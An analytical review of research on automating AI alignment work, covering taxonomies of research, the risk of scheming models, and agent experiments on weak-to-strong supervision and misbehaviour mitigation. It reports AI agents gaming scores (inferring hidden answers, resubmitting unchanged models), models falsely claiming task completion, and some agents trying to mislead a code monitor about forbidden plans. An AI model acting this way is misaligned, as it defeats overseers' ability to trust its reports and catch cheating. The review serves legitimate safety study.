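The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divided research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up or down, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. The next is what he called normal science, where people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Scientists can make predictions and test them, though there is no single score. Mathematics belongs in this group too, because people are good at checking it. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, without experiments or proofs to rely on.

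Carlsmith divides research by how people check an idea, not by how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. His typical examples of conceptual research are philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Some alignment work is also conceptual in this sense, including overall safety strategies and theories of what makes something an agent.

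Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He would then use the automated researchers to find better ways of judging the conceptual part. For instance, they could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and measure whether those people do better with AI help. Or they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them.

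He also partly answers Wentworth's point about trusting the process. Developers can train an AI on easy problems, check its work on somewhat harder ones, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems too hard for them to check. But this fails if the AI deliberately behaves well only on the problems they can check, so developers would first have to rule out that kind of deception.

One LessWrong reader responded to Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* by arguing that normal science also contains hidden conceptual work. For example, two measurements may seem to conflict only because one of them rests on an unnoticed assumption. The reader expected that some existing alignment experiments don't measure what the researchers think they measure. If so, experimental work, the category Carlsmith is most hopeful about, is less safe to automate than it looks, though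 further experiments can sometimes expose such mistakes.

### Honest mistakes

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research never try to deceive anyone. The paper focuses on the decision to deploy a new model. Before that decision, someone has to combine all the available research into an estimate of how likely the model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is badly wrong, a company could release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

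Making this estimate is a fuzzy task, one with no clear, checkable measure of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are a problem because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Researchers cannot safely test whether a model would abuse power by giving it real power. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they care about.

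They also have to judge how far pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 50% chance of missing the problem if the model was scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 1 in 1,000. If they all rest on one mistaken assumption and fail together, the chance is 1 in 2. The overall conclusion may therefore be much too confident even if every study is correct given its assumption.

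Human researchers have this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. Copies of the same model share blind spots, and they may produce so much research that people review it in a hurry. They can also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an AI might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", letting the model being tested know that it was a test.

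Models already make false reports about their work. When developers gave models impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They plausibly predict that people will increasingly miss them, but they support this with argument rather than measurement.

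In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the errors. Bowkis and colleagues share Soares's worry that this may happen too late in alignment research, because researchers might discover a mistaken safety estimate only after a company had deployed a misaligned AI.

Scalable oversight is supposed to help people make this kind of judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that present methods are good enough. Breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones is useful if people find the smaller ones easier, but someone still has to combine the answers. Existing methods have no good way to do that when the answers are uncertain and depend on the same hidden assumptions. This challenge to Leike's weaker claim is more specific than Wentworth's, because it applies even if AI helps people judge each study better.

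### Leike's ways around fuzzy tasks

In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its work on scalable oversight had focused on them for much of 2025. He didn't really know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers did not benefit from reasoning, so its methods could help little with them.

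Leike agreed that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he did not think the plan had to wait for a general solution. Researchers can already measure progress in several areas. In experiments where a weak supervisor trains a stronger model, for example, they can calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model that the method closes. They also have automated audits for models in public use. Leike thought that in other areas they could write detailed marking criteria and keep refining them until they were hard for the AI to exploit.

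Alignment research also requires research taste, the ability to tell which questions and results are worth pursuing. Leike suggested training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many things and filtering the results afterwards. The models could then replicate the most interesting findings many times. If none of this worked, people could keep making these decisions themselves, since doing so takes only a small fraction of his team's time. Automating the engineering alone would still let the team do much more research.

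This last suggestion is the most convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to solve the problem of fuzzy tasks first, though it leaves people with many more results to judge. The other suggestions help with some errors more than others. Replication will expose a chance result, but a model that repeats an experiment with the same mistaken assumption will probably get the same wrong answer. A score like PGR makes it easy to compare two methods, but people still have to judge whether a method that does well in the experiment would work on a superintelligence.

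The reader who had warned Leike that copies of one model would make the same mistakes also doubted that anyone could separate the fuzzy parts of research from the rest. A model that writes the code for an experiment makes dozens of small judgements, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, and people don't have time to check them all.

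## What AI systems have achieved as alignment researchers

In 2026 Anthropic began giving AI agents real alignment problems, choosing ones whose results a program could score. OpenAI's Superalignment team had posed the first of these in 2023 as a stand-in for the problem of people supervising an AI smarter than themselves.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model stands in for human supervisors and a larger model stands in for the superintelligence. The small model labels examples, with some mistakes, and researchers train the larger model on those labels. In the worst case, the larger model just learns to copy the small model, including its mistakes. But the larger model may already have learned enough about the task to infer what the labels should have been, and then it can perform better than the small model.

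Researchers measure this with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the larger model reaches if researchers train it on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the answers right, its student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

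These experiments only loosely resemble supervising a superintelligence. A small model's mistakes may be quite unlike a person's, and the larger model isn't trying to deceive its teacher. Calculating a PGR also requires the correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence often wouldn't have.

### Nine agents working on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The teacher and student were small Qwen models, with about half a billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent could write and run code, share findings with the others on a forum, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a vague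 starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and let the agents decide the rest.

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods scored each label by how well it fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, then trained only on the higher-scoring half. This method reached 0.75. Wen and colleagues called the idea "alien", though they could still follow it. They wrote that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have.

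The 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did. They could submit as many times as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that happened to do well on that test. Results on tasks the agents had not been working on are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47, still twice the human result, on judging computer code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code.

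The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic called this a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identified it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the best method would have done. The researchers suspected that their way of eliciting the model's own preferences was too crude. They also warned that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents developed them on.

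Some of the agents looked for ways around the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others worked out hidden answers from changes in their scores, or tried many random variations of a method and kept the luckiest. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

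This is good evidence for the premise that an AI of roughly human ability can make progress on alignment, as long as the problem has a score. It is less encouraging about whether people could trust an automated researcher's results, since they would have to check for tricks they had not thought of. The study also somewhat supports the worry that copies of one model will think alike. Without different starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

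### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

Anthropic's next study was closer to an alignment team's everyday work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to train misbehaviour out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time.

For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code to make sure the agent was not using test data or simply having the small model imitate a more capable one. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again.

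The score was the share of the safety gap closed, which is like PGR except that the ceiling is a perfect score. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once, and the researchers combined these results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 40%, rather than the 57% an ordinary average would give. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero.

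The table shows the result of the best method for each kind of misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported these results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper.

| Misbehaviour | What the model does wrong | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
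| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
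| Power seeking | Does harm or acquires things covertly for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements extended beyond the benchmarks the agents were working on. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The models also behaved better in almost all the automated audits.

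The results depended heavily on how many benchmarks the agents worked on. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. On the audits' scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method also achieved nearly all of the improvement. The researchers checked only four methods for each of these two problems, so they left open whether the benefit levels off as scores rise.

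The training also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the researchers' check because it could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic announced that the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The later version of the paper changed "preserving" general capability to "largely preserving" it.

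For comparison, the team asked 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and it took the agents 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The difference looks especially large in Anthropic's announcement because it compares the average for the agents' winning methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average for all six human proposals, which closed 20%. The winning methods came from long searches, while each human proposal was a single attempt.

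Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents without one, in 30 runs of each kind. This suggests that the agents did not need people to give them a direction, at least on problems with many published methods. They relied heavily on those methods, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used the same known technique.

Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. They caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, which may not work with a model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

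The study adds to the evidence that AI of about human ability can do useful alignment research. It provides less evidence about whether people can judge that research, because Chen and colleagues evaluated it mostly with benchmarks. They chose problems with benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about automating research in which people's own judgement is unreliable.

### A weaker model trains a stronger one

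The same paper includes an early test of the premise that each generation of AI can help align the next. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a slightly more capable model, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap in the audits, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training.

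This is the closest anyone in these studies came to doing what Leike proposed, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training. Sonnet also worked on the same ten kinds of misbehaviour that the audits measured, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

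In two longer experiments on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents worked on ten behaviours at once and improved all of them. They also found that they could easily raise the score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model got 48 points, but the researchers rejected it because it exceeded the limit they had set on needless refusals. The best version within the limit got 22.

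### Choosing which experiments to run

Much of a researcher's skill is in deciding what to try next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill in AI research generally. Their eight tasks included training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate choosing experiments from programming them, they had each model or person being tested describe experiments to the same coding agent, which ran them and reported the results. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

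Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the human standard. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months.

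The models were still worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness is worrying for alignment because a team could mistake a chance result for evidence that a model is safer.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs found none either. The human experts also produced no new ideas on these tasks. The tasks seem to reward combining known methods well, so they reveal little about whether AI or humans could invent the new ideas that MIRI thinks alignment needs.

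TasteVal supports the premise about AI's research ability more broadly than Anthropic's studies do, because its tasks come from several parts of the field. This breadth also strengthens the worry that AI will speed up capabilities at least as much as alignment. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation, since their tasks are much smaller and tidier than research at a leading company.

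### When there is no score to improve

In all these studies, people had decided beforehand what would count as success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models without a known measure by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks and telling the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Still, both models had to invent their own tests, as alignment researchers often do, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

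Alignment research without an agreed measure is harder still, because there is no hidden score to check the results against. Anthropic has tried to build a benchmark for one part of this research, judging which of two proposals for safety research is better. It looked for pairs on which experienced researchers tend to agree, and ended up with 92. It estimated that even on these pairs, a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answer only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

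People also have trouble judging what the agents have done. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, each of which produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of dense jargon. Researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated openly, and they often raised it without achieving the task's purpose. Three projects are too few to show how common this is, but they are some evidence against the premise that people can judge the research, even when it has a score.

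None of the models in these experiments was capable enough to test what MIRI calls the core problem. An agent that reduces sycophancy in a small model may be doing useful research without getting any closer to solving that problem. But Sonnet's work on Opus 4.8 is modest evidence that Leike's more limited aim of aligning a slightly better successor is achievable.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing benchmarks as conceptual research, even though the people who run experiments usually do it today. He expects AI to automate the experiments first and sees little need to speed that up. But he thinks this automation makes it more urgent for people to work out better measures for the AI agents to aim at.
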